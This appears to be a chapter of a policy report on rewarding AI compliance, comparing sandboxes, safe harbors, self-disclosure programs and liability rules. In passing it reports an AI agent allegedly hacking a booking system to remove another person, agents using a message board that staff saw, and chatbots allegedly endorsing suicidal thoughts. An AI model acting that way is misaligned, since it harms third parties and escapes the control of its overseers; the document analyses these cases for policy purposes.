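California's frontier law bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. For example, a developer might announce that its tests found no serious weakness. If its testers had found one and the press office never asked them, the statement may have been sincere, but it was not reasonable. If the testers had found nothing and an outsider discovers a weakness a year later with a method nobody had thought of, the developer should not be liable.

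The exemption is useful because, without it, lawyers would remove anything specific from a developer's safety reports. It applies only to what the developer says, so it doesn't excuse a developer for failing to follow its own framework.

Texas uses a purely subjective test, but for a smaller benefit. A defendant that believes in good faith that it has not violated the act can ask for an expedited hearing. The belief only has to be sincere, which is reasonable because the defendant gains only a faster hearing.

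Good faith has another meaning in the EU's sandboxes, where it describes how a company has to follow the authority's guidance. A company that obeyed the wording but hid a test result that would have changed the guidance should not count as acting in good faith.

A regulator usually has to infer what managers believed from records of what the company did, so it may as well base most rewards on that conduct. Asking about good faith is most useful for catching a company that kept all the right records but used them to mislead.

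### Sandboxes

In an EU regulatory sandbox, a company and an authority agree on a plan for developing or testing an AI system. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, Article 57 of the AI Act bars authorities from fining it for violating the Act.

The protection has limits. The company still has to compensate anyone it harms, and the authority can stop the test if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce. The company can also be fined under another law, unless the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the test and gave guidance. For example, if a hiring tool misused applicants' health data, a data protection authority that had taken no part in the test could still fine the vendor.

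The 2026 amendments should make that less common. The Council of the EU (2026) explains that data protection authorities should be involved in a sandbox when a system in it processes personal data. The AI Office can also run its own sandbox for some of the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies.

The Texas sandbox does almost the reverse of EU sandboxes, which relax the AI law while other laws usually still apply. It lets a company test an AI system for up to 36 months, or longer with good cause, without a license that state law would otherwise require. The attorney general and state agencies can't punish violations of any law the program has waived, but the program can never waive the Texas AI act's prohibitions.

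To join the sandbox, a company must describe its system, assess the effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, plan for things going wrong and prove that it complies with any federal AI laws. It then reports every quarter on performance, risks and user feedback. The department that runs the sandbox must tell the legislature each year how many companies take part. The sandbox depends on the budget, because the act excuses state agencies from its new duties in any year when the legislature has not specifically funded that work.

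Utah negotiates a separate agreement with each company, and the terms can include a cure period and lower fines. ElizaChat, which makes a mental health chatbot for teenagers, was an early participant. In January 2026 the state announced a program in which Doctronic's AI renews certain prescriptions, with doctors reviewing the first 250 in each class of medicine. The state had announced only a handful of these agreements by then.

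A sandbox with so few participants can't do much to change how an industry behaves, but officials may still learn a lot about a few systems. They should learn from Doctronic's renewals, for example, how often doctors disagree with the AI before the state decides whether to change the rules for everyone. However, a company could advertise its place in a sandbox as government approval, which would mislead patients about what the state has checked.

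### How Colorado and California gave up stronger protection

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had two protections. One was a presumption that a deployer had used reasonable care if it met a list of the act's other duties, including telling the attorney general about any discrimination within 90 days of discovering it.

The other protection was an affirmative defense. Under the text published by the Colorado General Assembly (2024), the company had to discover and fix the violation and otherwise comply with a recognized framework, such as NIST's together with ISO/IEC 42001. It had to discover the violation through adversarial testing, an internal review or feedback it had encouraged. The company had to prove all of this, and it could use the defense only against the attorney general.

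| | Colorado's 2024 defense | Texas defense |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company find the violation? | Yes | Yes |
| Must it fix the violation? | Yes | The text does not require it |
| Must it follow a risk management framework? | Always | Only if an internal review found the violation |

The Colorado version was closer to what a regulator should want, because it rewarded a company only for finding a problem and dealing with it. Its main weakness was the framework requirement. NIST lets each organization choose how much risk to tolerate, and nobody officially certifies compliance, so a company and the attorney general could easily have disagreed about whether the company had complied.

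Colorado's businesses mostly objected to the act's duties. Lathrop GPM (2026) mentions criticism of its broad risk management obligations and impact assessments. In December 2024, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce proposed limiting "algorithmic discrimination" to violations of existing discrimination law (*Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted*, 2024). When legislators replaced the act in 2026, companies lost its protections, but they also lost most of the duties that would have made those protections necessary, so the change was hardly a defeat for them.

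An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have presumed, in lawsuits over injuries or property damage, that a developer with a certified model had used reasonable care. The injured person would have had to rebut that presumption, which rested on a certificate from a private body that the developer had chosen and paid. The final text treats an audit only as relevant evidence and does not make a company liable just for failing to meet an identified standard.

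The clause on audits adds little to what courts could already do, since a defendant can normally use evidence of its precautions. The clause also does not favor defendants, because an injured person will want the jury to see an audit that found a fault the developer ignored.

Companies argue that they need stronger protection. A company may decide not to have an audit if it gets no definite protection in return. Clear protection would also help a small developer attract investors and customers, who can't judge its safety work for themselves.

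Consumer advocates reasonably reply that a person injured by an AI system has no control over the developer's precautions and usually can't see its records. If the audit was poor, a presumption in the developer's favor makes the injured person pay for the auditor's mistake. Unlike protection from fines, which costs only the state money, protection from lawsuits deprives the victim of compensation.

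California was right to drop the presumption while it has no approved verifiers and no record of how well they work. It could reconsider once officials have repeated some audits and know how often the auditors missed something. Reducing regulatory penalties for audited companies would be a safer first step.

Some legislators still favor strong protection. Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would shield developers from product liability suits if they tested their systems in line with "industry best practices" and sent the state attorney general a data sheet. The sheet would have to describe the training data, the foreseeable risks and the results of adversarial tests. Deployers would need only a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards. Developers would test their own systems and report the results, so the attorney general would need enough technical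 staff to notice a misleading sheet.

### An employer that reports its own biased tool

Suppose that in 2028 a retailer uses a vendor's tool to choose which applicants to interview. The retailer's analysts find that the tool selects 40% of the men and 30% of equally qualified women, which nobody intended. The company stops using the tool, has its recruiters reconsider the rejected women and tells the authorities.

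| Law | Did the retailer have to report the bias? | What does the report earn? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas act | No | Nothing, because unintended bias does not violate the act |
| Colorado's 2024 act, if it had survived | Yes, within 90 days | A step toward the presumption of reasonable care |
| Colorado's new act | No | No defense |
| EU AI Act | Yes, without undue delay | Some credit if the authority fines the retailer |

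In Texas, the retailer doesn't need protection from the AI act, but federal and state discrimination laws still apply. If some of the rejected women sue, their lawyers will want the analysts' report.

The position in Colorado is similar. Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that complying with the new act is no defense under other laws, and the cure period covers only violations of the act itself, such as a missing notice. The analysts' work could reduce the retailer's share of liability if it showed that the vendor had caused the bias, because the court divides liability by relative fault. But the retailer could use the analysis this way after a lawsuit began, without having reported anything.

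Under Colorado's repealed act, the retailer would have had a full defense against the attorney general if it had fixed the problem and could prove it had followed the right frameworks, but the women could still have sued.

In the EU, a deployer that has to suspend a high-risk system because of the risks it poses, including risks to fundamental rights, must also inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority. If the retailer monitored the tool properly, it has complied with the AI Act and doesn't need leniency, so the factors for setting fines matter only if it didn't.

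Suppose the retailer had failed to monitor the tool for a year. The authority would fine it €500,000 if it reported the failure along with the bias, or €1 million if it stayed silent and the authority found out, which has a 20% chance of happening. Silence then has an expected cost of €200,000, so halving the fine is not enough to make the retailer report. An additional fine of more than €1.5 million for hiding the bias would be enough, and the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, for a large company that breaks its duties as a deployer. In the EU, the incentive to report therefore has to come mostly from the penalty for silence, though a predictable discount could have provided much of it.

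A cautious lawyer in Texas or Colorado would probably advise the retailer to fix the tool and report nothing. Colorado's repealed act was the only one of the four laws that both required the report and specified in advance what a careful company would get in return.

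## What rewards for compliance achieved in other industries

The AI laws are too new to show whether rewards for compliance work, so the best evidence comes from older fields such as pollution control, aviation, corporate crime and data security. In pollution control, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has spent three decades trying to get companies to ignore the advice a cautious lawyer would give that retailer.

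### The EPA's offer to companies that report themselves

Under the EPA's Audit Policy, which began in 1995, a company can avoid much of a fine if it finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and, in most cases, corrects it within 60. The company must report the violation before the EPA would probably have found it anyway. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify. The EPA can still take back whatever the company saved by breaking the law. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) lists this among the policy's perceived shortcomings.

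More than 10,000 companies and other organizations have used EPA's self-disclosure policy, according to The National Law Review. In fiscal year 2025, EPA processed 538 disclosures and audit agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities. EPA gives new owners tailored terms for problems that began before they bought a facility. This is sensible because a new owner has little reason to hide somebody else's violation.

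Most violations that companies disclose are minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations companies disclosed from 1994 to 1999 with those regulators detected, and found that over 90% of the disclosed ones concerned reporting or record-keeping.

The way the EPA calculates fines may explain this. Suppose a factory saved $100,000 by not installing a filter, and the rest of the fine would be $300,000. If it reports itself, it pays only the $100,000 it saved. If it stays silent and the EPA has a 20% chance of catching it, it can expect to pay $80,000, so silence is cheaper. A factory that forgot to file a form may have saved only $1,000, and the rest of its fine would be $30,000. With the same chance of being caught, it can expect to pay $6,200 if it stays silent, so it does better to report itself and pay $1,000.

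A similar offer to AI developers would probably bring in many late forms. But a developer that skipped a month of safety tests to launch before a competitor may have gained many millions of dollars, which it would have to give up if it reported this. As with the retailer, a higher penalty for not reporting would be the better incentive.

### Did those companies improve?

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported themselves later complied better and polluted less, and that regulators inspected them less. An earlier version (Toffel and Short, 2008) describes how this was tested, though its figures may differ from the published ones.

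They matched 688 facilities that had reported violations with facilities that had not, for a total sample of 19,986. The matched facilities were in the same industry and had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. They then compared how often inspectors visited the facilities and how often the facilities accidentally released toxic chemicals, for example when a tank ruptured.

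| Facilities that reported themselves | Change in accidental releases | Change in inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| With a clean recent record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| With recent violations | No clear change | No clear change |

A typical facility had averaged 1.7 releases a year, so the 20% drop amounts to about 0.35 fewer a year. A clean record here means regulators had found no violations in the year of the report or the two years before it.

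Companies chose whether to report, so the policy may not have caused the improvement. A factory might have hired a better manager who both reported the old violations and repaired the tanks. The two groups had similar trends beforehand, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The figures on accidental releases also come from the companies themselves.

The EPA never promised fewer inspections, and its staff disagreed about how to interpret a company's report. One inspector told the researchers that a facility that made a mistake in one area was probably making mistakes in others. A company deciding whether to report could not know whether its inspector would take that view or a more sympathetic one.

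*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies keep their promises to police themselves. Companies were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions or had poor records. A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice just after an official has mentioned recalls may therefore do only the minimum.

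Researchers disagree about whether inspections also make companies more likely to report their own violations. Toffel and Short cite earlier studies that found a link. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that used the Audit Policy with 551 that had not, and found no evidence of a link. But regulators had already caught the second group breaking the law, so those companies had probably had more inspections than average, which could have hidden an effect.

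The most useful lesson for AI is that a supervisor should not relax its checks on a company just because the company has reported itself, but should also consider its past record. Most AI developers have almost no compliance record yet, and because their models change from year to year, a good record is weaker evidence than it is for a company that keeps using the same storage tanks.

### Responsible Care and the nuclear industry

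The American chemical industry created its Responsible Care program in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members of the main trade association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes did not specify how far a company had to cut pollution. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and in the program's first decade the association never expelled a member for falling short.

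*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. It compared each facility's toxicity-weighted emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business and then improved more slowly than companies that stayed out.

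The second result disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, though that test could use only the few companies that joined or left during the study. The safest conclusion is that the program did not speed up its members' progress. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a trade association could easily have presented that drop as the program's achievement.

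Later research suggests the program did better on accidents than on pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants, but their companion study found that members had fewer industrial accidents. This makes sense because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbors. A voluntary AI program might similarly do more to prevent the theft of a model's weights than to prevent the model from harming outsiders.

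The chemical industry eventually changed the program. In response to the research, the industry said it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

Nuclear operators had a stronger form of self-regulation from the start. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research crediting it with reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, government regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish a plant that ignored its peers. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

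Frontier AI also has few companies, so peer inspection could work in principle. But developers compete much harder than the nuclear operators did, and they would hesitate to let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model. Without a regulator that can act on the findings, their voluntary frameworks resemble the early Responsible Care program more than the nuclear industry's peer inspections.

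### Inspections without a reward

A reward program is only worth having if it adds something to ordinary inspections, so inspections are a useful baseline. Their effects are hard to measure because inspectors often go to workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint. These workplaces are more dangerous than average, and some would have become safer without an inspection. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that standard comparisons can therefore produce very inaccurate results.

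California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which avoids this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The study found no effect on employment, wages, sales or the companies' survival.

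Inspections could also reduce recorded injuries by leading employers to discourage claims. But minor injuries are the easiest to hide, so if this explained the drop, injury costs should have fallen by a smaller percentage than the number of injuries, and they fell by a larger one. The result on jobs is less certain, because a study of 818 workplaces could miss a small effect.

Air pollution inspections also seem to work. *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) found that plants' emissions were 15% lower on average after an inspection, although regulators had not chosen those plants at random.

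Inspections of AI developers might have a similar effect, but nobody could measure it this way. Suppose ten developers each have five serious incidents a year, and a supervisor inspects a random half of them. If inspections prevent 9% of incidents, the inspected group will have about 23 a year and the other group 25. Chance alone often produces a gap that large, so the supervisor would need nearly 40 years of data to be reasonably sure that the inspections had helped. Authorities that supervise thousands of employers that use AI hiring tools could get a result from such an experiment much sooner.

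A workplace inspector also knows what a missing machine guard looks like and how to fix it, while AI inspectors will often have to work out what the hazard is first.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain, but United had warned only its own pilots. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to the crash investigation.

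Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can use the Aviation Safety Reporting System to report anything they think made flying less safe. The FAA pays for the system, but the reports go to NASA, which removes the names and cannot punish the people who file them. Under a rule cited in the FAA's *Business Rules*, the FAA cannot use the reports as evidence for enforcement, except for information about crimes and accidents, which the system excludes. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board.

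If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who reported it can avoid the penalty, though not the finding of a violation. According to CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the pilot must have:

- broken the rule by accident
- committed no crime, caused no accident and shown no lack of competence
- had no other violation in the previous five years
- sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it

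Nobody knows how many accidents this has prevented. The US Government Accountability Office, which Toffel and Short quote, found in 2004 that the FAA and NASA had no formal national program to measure its effectiveness. The number of reports is weak evidence, because people choose what to report and fewer than 20% of reports enter the database. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. The best evidence that the protection works is that people have kept sending reports, including about their own mistakes.

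With a similar system, the OpenAI staff who saw agents using a message board in May 2026 could have safely told someone outside the company. Since a technical institute such as CAISI has no power to fine anyone, it could run the system. The system would have to protect employees from their employers, which matters less in aviation because pilots usually worry most about the FAA. Reports would also be harder to anonymize than in aviation, where many airlines fly the same aircraft. A detailed account of a new model's behavior might immediately identify the developer, and perhaps the team.

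### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

Aviation also shows the risk of trusting companies to check themselves. The FAA relied on Boeing employees to approve parts of the 737 MAX's design. In a 2020 report, a committee of the House of Representatives examined how this arrangement had worked for MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a fault in a single sensor.

In 2012, the software that later contributed to both fatal crashes activated unexpectedly in a simulator. The Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. Four of the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents with this authority said they had experienced potential undue pressure.

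These employees had official authority, technical knowledge and a duty to the public, but Boeing still paid their salaries and decided their promotions. A developer's responsible officer is in the same position. An AI regulator that accepts such an officer's approval should at least hear directly from the people who ran the tests, and should protect them if they disagree with the officer.

### Leniency for corporate crime

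Since 1991, American courts have used a formula that gives companies credit for compliance programs. A company normally starts with five points, and more points mean a higher fine. An effective compliance program removes three points. Reporting the crime promptly, cooperating and accepting responsibility together remove five. If the base fine is $10 million and nothing else affects the score, the possible fines are as follows:

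| What the company did | Range for the fine |
|---|---|
| Neither | $10 million to $20 million |
| Had an effective program | $4 million to $8 million |
| Had an effective program, reported and cooperated | $500,000 to $2 million |

These discounts are much larger and more predictable than anything in the AI laws. Yet the US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that courts had given credit for an effective program to only 11 of the nearly 5,000 organizations sentenced since 1992. Companies with good programs may never have reached court because prosecutors decided not to charge them. Or perhaps few companies had a program that worked, or courts were reluctant to call a program effective after it had failed to prevent a crime.

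The Justice Department can also reward a company before any trial. Under a policy revised in May 2025, its Criminal Division declines to prosecute a company that voluntarily reports a crime, cooperates fully and fixes the cause, if there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profit from the crime. There is little evidence on whether the policy has reduced crime, partly because nobody can count the crimes that remain secret.

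Promises to improve can also be hard to enforce. In 2021 the US Justice Department agreed to postpone prosecuting Boeing over the 737 MAX in return for $2.5 billion in payments and a better compliance program. In 2024 it concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to put such a program in place, but in 2025 it agreed not to prosecute.

The evidence is better for price-fixing. In 1993 the US Department of Justice began automatically granting amnesty to the first member of a cartel to report it before an investigation started. Nathan Miller found in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) that the number of cartels discovered rose soon afterward and then fell below its earlier level. One would expect this pattern if the policy first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones, though Miller had to infer the number of undiscovered cartels from the number discovered.

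Cartel members report partly because they fear another member will do so first. A developer hiding a dangerous test result has no partner who might report it. But several companies may know about a fault in a hiring tool, and a regulator could offer the largest penalty discount to the first one to report it. Employees who can report safely also put pressure on a developer to come forward.

### Ohio's cybersecurity safe harbor

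The closest precedent for the defenses in the AI laws is an Ohio law from 2018. Under it, a company sued for carelessness after a data breach can defend itself by proving that it had a written security program in line with a recognized framework, such as NIST's. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* describes the law as an incentive to adopt such programs. Utah and other states later passed similar laws, and Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws That Provide Affirmative Defenses* notes that these laws aim to encourage good practice even in industries with no specific security rules.

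The defense does not apply to claims for breach of contract or violation of a statute. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* adds that the defense may be hard to prove because many of the frameworks are too general to show exactly what a company had to do. Colorado's 2024 defense had the same weakness.

More than eight years after Ohio's law passed, there appears to be no published study of whether it improved companies' security or reduced breaches. Legislators who cite the law as a model for AI can therefore show that other states copied it, but not that it worked. Researchers could compare Ohio with states that have no such defense, but breach counts would be hard to interpret because better security can also lead companies to discover and report more breaches.

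### When rewards seem to work

Rewards worked best when somebody else might have discovered the violation anyway. Cartel members feared that other members would report them, and companies that kept their promises to the EPA tended to be those that regulators watched closely. Responsible Care's members had much less to fear. Andrew King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective industry programs use outside pressure and impartial checks, often by third parties. In the Gujarat experiment, pollution also fell once auditors started reporting truthfully to a regulator that punished extreme violations.

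Competence also mattered. The EPA's policy was followed by improvement at facilities that already had clean records, and a discount cannot make up for staff who don't know how to run a plant safely. The EPA and the aviation system also exclude the worst conduct from their rewards and set short deadlines for reporting. No study has tested how much these limits contribute, but they address the main danger in the economic models, that leniency lowers the expected penalty for deliberate misconduct.

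These conditions are easier to meet for some kinds of AI than for others.

| | Hiring and credit tools | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Could an outsider discover the violation? | Sometimes, by comparing results for different groups | Seldom, if it happens inside a laboratory |
| Is there a past record to judge? | Often, for banks and large employers | Very little |
| Could researchers measure the effect of a reward? | Yes, because thousands of companies use such tools | Hardly, because there are few developers and disasters are rare |

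A regulator could test rewards on hiring tools first, for example by offering a fixed discount to a random half of employers and checking both groups afterward. The results would be more informative about ordinary compliance than about catastrophic risk, but they would still be better evidence than most current laws are based on.

The small number of frontier model developers is also an advantage. The EPA needs companies to report their own violations partly because it cannot inspect every facility often enough. At the pace assumed earlier for the AI Office, a supervisor with ten full-time staff could thoroughly examine ten developers every year, so it would not need to offer fewer inspections in return for reports. It could save its rewards for information that even a good inspection would not find, such as a near miss that only one team noticed.

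## Civil liability and insurance

A supervisor could inspect ten frontier developers every year, but not every bank, hospital and shop that uses AI. Courts can hold these organisations liable without inspectors, because injured people bring the cases themselves. The prospect of paying damages gives an organisation a reason to be careful and gives its insurer a reason to check its precautions.

### Negligence and strict liability

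Under negligence law, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Economists usually interpret this as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a vendor could eliminate a 10% chance of a break-in that does $5 million of damage by stopping its AI agent from reaching outside computers. The precaution is worth $500,000. A vendor that skips it is negligent if it costs $300,000, but not if it costs $700,000, in which case the victim bears the loss.

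Under strict liability, the vendor pays in both cases. It would still buy the precaution only at $300,000, so the two rules produce the same level of care if courts judge care accurately. Shavell (1980) explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that the rules differ in how much of a risky activity companies undertake. A careful vendor pays nothing under negligence, so it ignores the remaining accidents when it decides how many agents to sell. Under strict liability, the vendor has to take those accidents into account, and the court does not have to decide which tests a developer should have run.

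A negligence rule rewards honest effort more than strict liability does, because those who take reasonable care are not liable even if harm occurs. Strict liability rewards a precaution only if it prevents harm.

Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability. A seller can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, but many American courts call a design defective only if a safer one was reasonably available. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that courts that see AI as socially useful will not impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. Victims would then have to prove that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Another law professor, Anat Lior, points out that they can sometimes do this without seeing inside the system. If a self-driving car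 runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone.

### Shavell on liability and regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better.

| Factor | Liability works better if | A catastrophe caused by a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The company understands the risk better than the regulator does | Favors liability, since the developer knows far more |
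| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm | Favors regulation |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can find out who harmed them and prove it | Often favors regulation, because an attack may be hard to trace |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so courts have few cases | Favors liability |

Small harms can also escape liability. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. That person was wronged, but is unlikely to hire a lawyer over one fitness class. If an agent did this to a million people, the total harm would be large, but there might still be no lawsuit unless someone organized a class action or an attorney general stepped in.

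Shavell (1984) found in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulators set imperfect rules because they lack information, and under liability alone, companies take too little care if they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay damages. For AI, this suggests that regulation should set a minimum standard, while liability gives companies a reason to do more when they know of a danger the regulator has missed.

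### Companies that cannot pay

A company worth $10 billion that causes a $100 billion loss can pay at most a tenth of it. Its shareholders lose their investment, and the victims bear the other $90 billion.

If the chance of such a loss is one in 1,000 each year, the expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million. A safeguard that halves the risk would save society $50 million a year and the company $5 million. If the safeguard costs $30 million a year, the company has no financial reason to buy it, even under strict liability and even if courts never make mistakes.

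The largest developers are worth much more than $10 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. But most of that value depends on future sales and would shrink quickly after a catastrophe, so victims could collect much less. A large enough disaster could also destroy the courts and markets that compensation depends on.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed a partial solution in which punitive damages cover the catastrophic risk when the same conduct causes a smaller accident. Suppose careless containment of AI agents has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with $90 billion of harm, which the developer could never pay for. The expected harm is $9 million. If the same carelessness has a 10% chance of causing a minor break-in that ends in a successful lawsuit, punitive damages of $90 million in that lawsuit would make the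 developer bear the catastrophe's full expected harm.

The idea is sound in theory, but a court would need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the break-in did $2 million of damage, Weil's award would be 45 times the compensation. Legislation could help courts make the estimate, but it could not remove a constitutional limit.

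### Product liability in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a business. The manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect, including one it introduces in a later update, even if it was careful. A company that supplied a defective component, such as the model inside a medical chatbot, can also be liable.

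The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of damage, so a violation of the AI Act could help a victim win compensation. In especially complex cases, the court can presume a defect when the claimant shows only that one is likely.

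A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers will probably use this defense often. The defense depends on what anyone could have known, so a developer gains nothing by not looking for defects.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so it would not help a woman whom a hiring tool ranked too low or a borrower whom a bank wrongly refused.

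The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove fault under national law, including in discrimination cases. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with fault claims must now rely on each country's ordinary rules, which gives companies less reason to worry about the harms that individuals find hardest to prove.

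### Lawsuits against chatbot makers

American courts have often treated software as a service, which would place it outside product liability. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will extend strict product liability to language models. But in May 2025 a federal judge let a product liability claim over a chatbot proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. In that case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

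In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. By November, the families suing were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026).

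Causation will probably be the hardest issue. The families have to show that ChatGPT contributed to a death, when the person may have been ill for years and made the final decision. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI raises the related defense that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That defense would be weaker if the company's monitoring had flagged the conversations, so a careless company might decide it is safer not to monitor. Courts can discourage this by asking what a reasonable developer would have noticed.

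The cases against Meta offer a promising model for plaintiffs suing AI companies. US law generally protects online services from claims over content that other people post, so the plaintiffs challenged the product's design instead. In March 2026, one jury awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* predicts the same strategy in the insurer Nippon Life's suit accusing OpenAI of practicing law without a license. OpenAI may be in a weaker position than Meta because ChatGPT writes its own answers.

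State governments have also started to sue. On 14 October, eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated complaints against OpenAI, making many claims similar to those Meta had settled in August (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These suits matter for Shavell's third factor because a state can sue over harms too small or scattered for the victims to sue over themselves.

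### Federal proposals

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new AI rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On 9 October, a new White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, or face unspecified consequences.

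Existing law may not be strong enough to hold anyone liable for what AI agents do. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. According to Stanciuc, Weil warned that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, and nobody would be legally responsible. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, adds that few precedents establish how careful developers must be or how they share responsibility with the businesses that deploy their agents.

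Several bills would settle some of this.

| Proposal | When the developer would be liable |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | For negligent design, failure to warn, a broken warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | If it broke a duty of care |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (autumn 2026) | If it designed an agent recklessly |
| Trahan's draft CLAIM Act (October 2026) | Even if it took reasonable care |

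Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could ask the court to be dismissed from a case if the developer was available and solvent. This would protect small businesses without leaving victims to collect from a bankrupt company. Bexis (2025) objected that the bill relied on supposed findings about chatbots when no court had yet held a chatbot maker liable.

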